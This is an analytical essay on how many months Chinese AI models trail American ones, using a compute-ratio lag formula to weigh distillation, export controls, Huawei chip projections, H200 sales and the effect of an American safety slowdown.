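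Copying methods helps more, because the follower avoids some of the research. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But leaders copy too, especially from open-weight models. Z.ai and MiniMax also still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

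Distillation passes the test best, since only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Evidence on how much compute it saves is limited. Olmo 3, an American open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If so, distillation could explain the whole difference between the formula and the measurements, and the rest of its effect could offset delays in learning methods.

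#### The wrong compute ratio

The true R could also be smaller than the estimates. The national ratio counts chips that serve customers, recommend videos or sit idle, while R in the formula should cover only the compute used for the best models. If American companies use a larger share of their chips for customers than Chinese companies do, the gap in training compute is narrower than the gap in chips. Lin said that existing commitments took up most of Alibaba's compute, which suggests the opposite.

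Comparing single training runs makes K3's short lag even harder to explain. K3's estimated pre-training compute is about 1/23 of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. That gap would imply a lag of about 15 months, far longer than anyone measured for K3 on general tests. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so it is a poor stand-in for the American frontier.

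The first reasoning models also fit the formula poorly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. The formula gives a lag of 11 months, but R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was new and brought large gains for little compute, so a company with few chips could get most of the benefit. The formula assumes smooth progress and fails when much of the progress comes from one idea that needs little compute.

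#### Flattering tests

Public benchmarks may understate the lag. On held-out benchmarks, open-weight models trail by eight to ten months, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for R between 7 and 10. If these private tests are more reliable than the public ones, the formula leaves little of the lag unexplained. Counting the stronger models that American companies have not released would lengthen the lag further.

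The formula's inputs are too uncertain to show which of these explanations is right. Changing a from 3 to 4 shortens the predicted lag by about a month, and halving R shortens it by about three months, so ordinary errors in the inputs could change the prediction by as much as the difference to be explained. The formula does show that a tenfold shortage of chips is compatible with a lag of well under a year, so a short lag doesn't prove that chips don't matter.

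### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz and colleagues use a more general version of this reasoning. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as methods get better. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 because both improved.

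This has two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. Every developer also gets more performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect. The access effect explains why Moonshot could afford a capability in 2025 that only OpenAI had in 2024. OpenAI has meanwhile built more capable models because of the performance effect. As long as everyone learns the same methods and more compute still improves performance, capabilities will keep spreading and the biggest spenders will keep reaching new ones first.

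The lead can still shrink or lose its value. Extra compute brings almost no advantage on tasks where performance is already near its ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A lead matters more in zero-sum contests such as financial trading, where a small advantage can bring most of the profit. A leader can also give up its advantage by publishing its model's weights, since others then get the performance without paying for the training.

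Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to pull further ahead in practice, because leaders had historically increased their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods secret. Leaders have become more secretive since 2023. It is less clear whether they are still growing faster, since Moonshot increased its pre-training compute four- to sevenfold between K2 and K3, at least as fast as McGuire's average for the frontier. The theory doesn't specify how steep the curves are, so it predicts that a lag will persist but not how many months long it will be.

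### Experiments and users

Lennart Heim, one of the paper's authors, applied this thinking to export controls in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many different products or large quantities, and each unit costs more. Likewise, a country with few chips can concentrate enough of them on an important training run, but the shortage limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they train at once and how many people can use them.

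In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim describes how the effects of having fewer chips build up. Researchers run fewer experiments and learn less. The company might serve one million users instead of ten million, so it collects less data and earns less money, and it can then buy fewer chips for its next model. AI systems also increasingly help with AI research, and a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI systems for that work.

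Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Moonshot trained one of the world's best models and then had to turn away subscribers within days. Heim also thought a compute shortage would limit the number of leading companies, but China has at least as many developers near the frontier as the United States. Liang reportedly complained that China had too many. Sharing designs probably made so many developers possible, because each company could skip some experiments.

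Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index they did not. He was more cautious about later years, when the controls could hurt more if training keeps moving to larger clusters. China would need about 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to equal 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

In the same interview, the historian Chris Miller noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States at the time, which is odd for a country that is short of them. Either the shortage was not severe or Chinese companies had little demand for compute. This objection was much weaker by late 2026, when Huawei was raising its prices sharply.

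### The case that compute matters less

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the United States can preserve a capability gap by denying China compute. It cites a fall in the gap from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. The first figure resembles the 2024 peak on Epoch AI's index, and the second is close to the shortest lags on any test in 2026. If the two figures come from different measures, that may explain part of the fall. CAISI's figures would still show a real improvement since 2024, which the formula with a constant R does not predict.

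Greater efficiency could explain the improvement. Analysts who spoke to Osmonbekov offered it as an alternative to the US agencies' claim that Chinese companies caught up by training on American models. Efficiency shortens the lag only if the follower is more efficient than the leader. A method that halves DeepSeek's training costs shortens the lag by about three months, but only until American companies read DeepSeek's report and adopt the method. Since Chinese developers publish most of their methods and American ones do not, this sharing ought to favor the Americans.

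If returns diminish, so that each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the last, the formula's lag does not change, because the follower faces the same returns and reaches each level of quality as late as before. But the difference in quality between the leader and the follower shrinks, and customers may stop caring about it.

The lag would shrink if returns fell so far that American companies stopped building larger models. A follower with a tenth of the compute would then catch up in about 11 months and stay level. There was little sign of this in 2026. Kyle Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion across three years. These companies evidently expect the returns to continue, though they could be wrong.

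### Projections

#### Huawei's output to 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It assumes that Chinese factories won't get the most advanced lithography machines before then from either ASML or Chinese suppliers. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. It would have to do this mainly by putting more or larger dies into each package, and one faulty part can ruin an expensive package.

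In the projection for 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips deliver nine times as much compute per gigabyte of HBM. Nvidia would therefore produce 99 times as much total compute as Huawei if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, leaving Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's total. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would have about as much HBM as Nvidia, but its weaker chips would still limit it to a ninth of Nvidia's compute, or 11%.

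In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip with this design is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, made with a much finer process. The forecast could be too pessimistic if China built advanced lithography machines sooner, but such machines would need time to reach large-scale production.

#### Three million H200s

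The United States could change the ratio faster than Huawei can. In December 2025, McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, the first year's sales alone would provide more computing power than China could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the first year's chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one place, each would have a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one then operating.

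The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on models. ChinaTalk's count of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China and an American advantage of 9 to 1 imply an American total of about 25 million. Adding three million H200s to China's total would cut the ratio to a little over 4 to 1 and, with a = 3, shorten the lag by about three and a half months, which is a large effect for a single decision.

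Actual sales will probably be far smaller. On the same assumptions, the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to allow in would shorten the lag by about ten days. They could make a bigger difference to the individual companies that received them. A company with 20,000 H100-equivalents that obtained another 100,000 would have six times as much compute, which under the formula would shorten its lag by more than eight months.

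#### One national project

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, bases its forecast on this difference between a country's compute and a company's. The group, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. Many companies share each country's chips. If China put two-thirds of its share into one project, that project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with perhaps 15% to 20% for the leading American company.

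In the group's scenario, China begins doing this in 2026 and stays three to six months behind through 2028. The formula gives a lag of two to three months for a ratio of 1.5 to 2, so the scenario leaves some time to learn methods. In reality, Beijing offered H200s to several competing companies in 2026, and Chinese developers still trained their models separately. Concentrating chips in one project would also take away chips that the other companies need to serve customers, and one project would try fewer approaches than half a dozen rivals do.

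The group concluded that China's larger pool of talent could not compensate for its smaller supply of chips. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research staff, all as good as the best people in the field, speeds up progress only 25-fold because researchers have to wait for compute. This result depends on the model, but companies' budgets also support the conclusion. The group estimates that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor.

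#### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stops large-scale distillation and spreads American AI abroad, and has a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese companies use American chips to catch up or overtake it. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends. The paper also assumes that AI will be powerful enough by 2028 to transform economies and military power.

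A 12-month lead is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With a = 3, that ratio gives a lag of 11 months. If Chinese developers also lost access to the outputs of American models, they would lose a shortcut, and the lag could reach a year or more.

A lead of 24 months is much harder to reach, because it would take a compute gap of about 160 times (12.6 squared) or some other advantage. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research, which would favor whoever has the best models and the most chips. But even if American methods improved sixfold a year while Chinese ones improved threefold, the lag would grow by only about 2.6 months a year, reaching about 12 months by mid-2028. A much longer lead would require far greater acceleration or almost no growth in China's chip supply.

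Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, but in July Moonshot published the weights of K3.

#### Rhodium's warning

The research firm Rhodium Group thinks American debate pays too much attention to chips and models. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns against the belief that the United States can "lock in" its present lead. It compares the United States, China and their partners in eight layers of technology, from raw materials to the devices that people use. China is strong at both ends. It dominates the supply of magnets, batteries and critical minerals, and could withhold them if Washington tightened chip controls. It also makes most of the robots, drones and other machines in which companies may want to use AI.

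According to Rhodium Group, the controls encouraged China to focus on spreading cheap models through its economy, where a lag of several months matters less. The State Council wants AI agents and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although these targets are vague and hard to measure. Rhodium's argument is compatible with the projections for chips, because a country could stay a year behind on models and still earn more from the machines that run them.

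### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics say the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* reports "quiet confidence" in China and says many people there think the chip war has only helped Chinese companies. The mechanism is plausible, because customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Huawei's, and the revenue pays for better products and software.

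The timing of Chinese policy weakens the claim. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip investment fund years before the 2022 controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 and wanted buyers to use their H200s only for training, so Huawei would probably have had a protected market for inference even if Washington had allowed unlimited sales.

More demand also does little for a company that already sells everything it makes. Huawei's output in 2026 depends on memory and on how many working dies it gets from each wafer, and American equipment controls limit both. Chip restrictions may therefore bring Huawei customers that equipment restrictions keep it from supplying. Critics who treat the two as one policy miss this. If Washington relaxed the equipment rules and kept the chip rules, the backfire argument would be much stronger.

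The controls appear to have deprived China of more compute than they have led it to produce. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei should make that year. China's share might have fallen without the controls, but it would have to have fallen very far to reverse the result, especially since Huawei would have made some of its chips anyway.

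CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that controls will not keep China from advanced chipmaking indefinitely, given its resources and talent. AI Futures Project thinks that China could make significant numbers of competitive chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States and its allies strictly enforce controls on equipment. On that view, the controls would delay China by several years, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how much AI advances in that time.

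### If American labs slowed down

These projections all assume that American companies keep developing models as fast as they can. In 2026, some people in the industry and in Washington discussed slowing down to gain time for safety work, and the usual objection was that China would catch up. On December 1, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argued that the present lag can't settle the matter, which depends on how the lag would change if the leaders slowed.

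They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American-derived part, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. If the American-derived part is large, a slowdown in American progress would also slow Chinese progress.

A small extension of the lag formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share h of Chinese progress is homegrown and the rest slows in step with American progress. If American labs cut their pace to a fraction s of normal, Chinese developers close a lag of L months after

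T = L / (h × (1 − s))

With a lag of seven months, this gives:

| Homegrown share (h) | American labs stop (s = 0) | American labs work at half speed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 28 months |
| 25% | 28 months | 56 months |

If modest safety measures slowed American labs by 5%, even a fully independent China would need almost 12 years to catch up. This supports the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures have too small an effect to decide the race.

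Nobody knows h, the proportion of each foreign release that depends on the public capabilities of American models. *America First*, an essay whose argument its author calls speculation, proposes measuring it for each release. That would be difficult, because only the developer could train the same model without American outputs and compare the two.

The formula also makes a pause look safer than it would be. A follower can keep learning from a better model while it is available, even if its developer has stopped working on the next one. Chinese developers could therefore keep distilling Claude and GPT until they had nearly matched them, and would have to rely on homegrown progress only after that. If American labs paused development but kept selling their models, the time to catch up could be close to the seven months in the top row, whatever the value of h.

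*America First* suggests that American labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research. Chinese developers would then have no better models to learn from. This would protect the American lead, but it would gain little time for safety if the internal models were themselves dangerous.

Better defenses against distillation would have some of the same effect without delaying customers, which is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation as both important and fixable. But the Reuters review of Chinese documents links the use of American models' output to China's effort to offset the chip curbs, so tighter chip controls could increase demand for distillation.

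Washington could also reduce the American-derived part by limiting compute. Rented chips make up just over a million of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese developers lost all of them under the November 2026 rule, the compute gap would grow by more than half. The lag would grow by about two months, from seven to nine, which is the upper limit in Ahmed's warning. Smuggled and imported chips already in China would keep working.

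Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country considering a pause must also get serious about securing Chinese restraint. An agreement would matter most in a long pause, after Chinese developers had matched existing American models and could continue on their own. In a short pause, the United States would have a safeguard that doesn't depend on Beijing's cooperation, because its companies would still have about nine times as much compute as China's. If they resumed work, they could train a much larger model than any Chinese developer could and would probably regain the lead within one training run, unless China had used the pause to automate its AI research.
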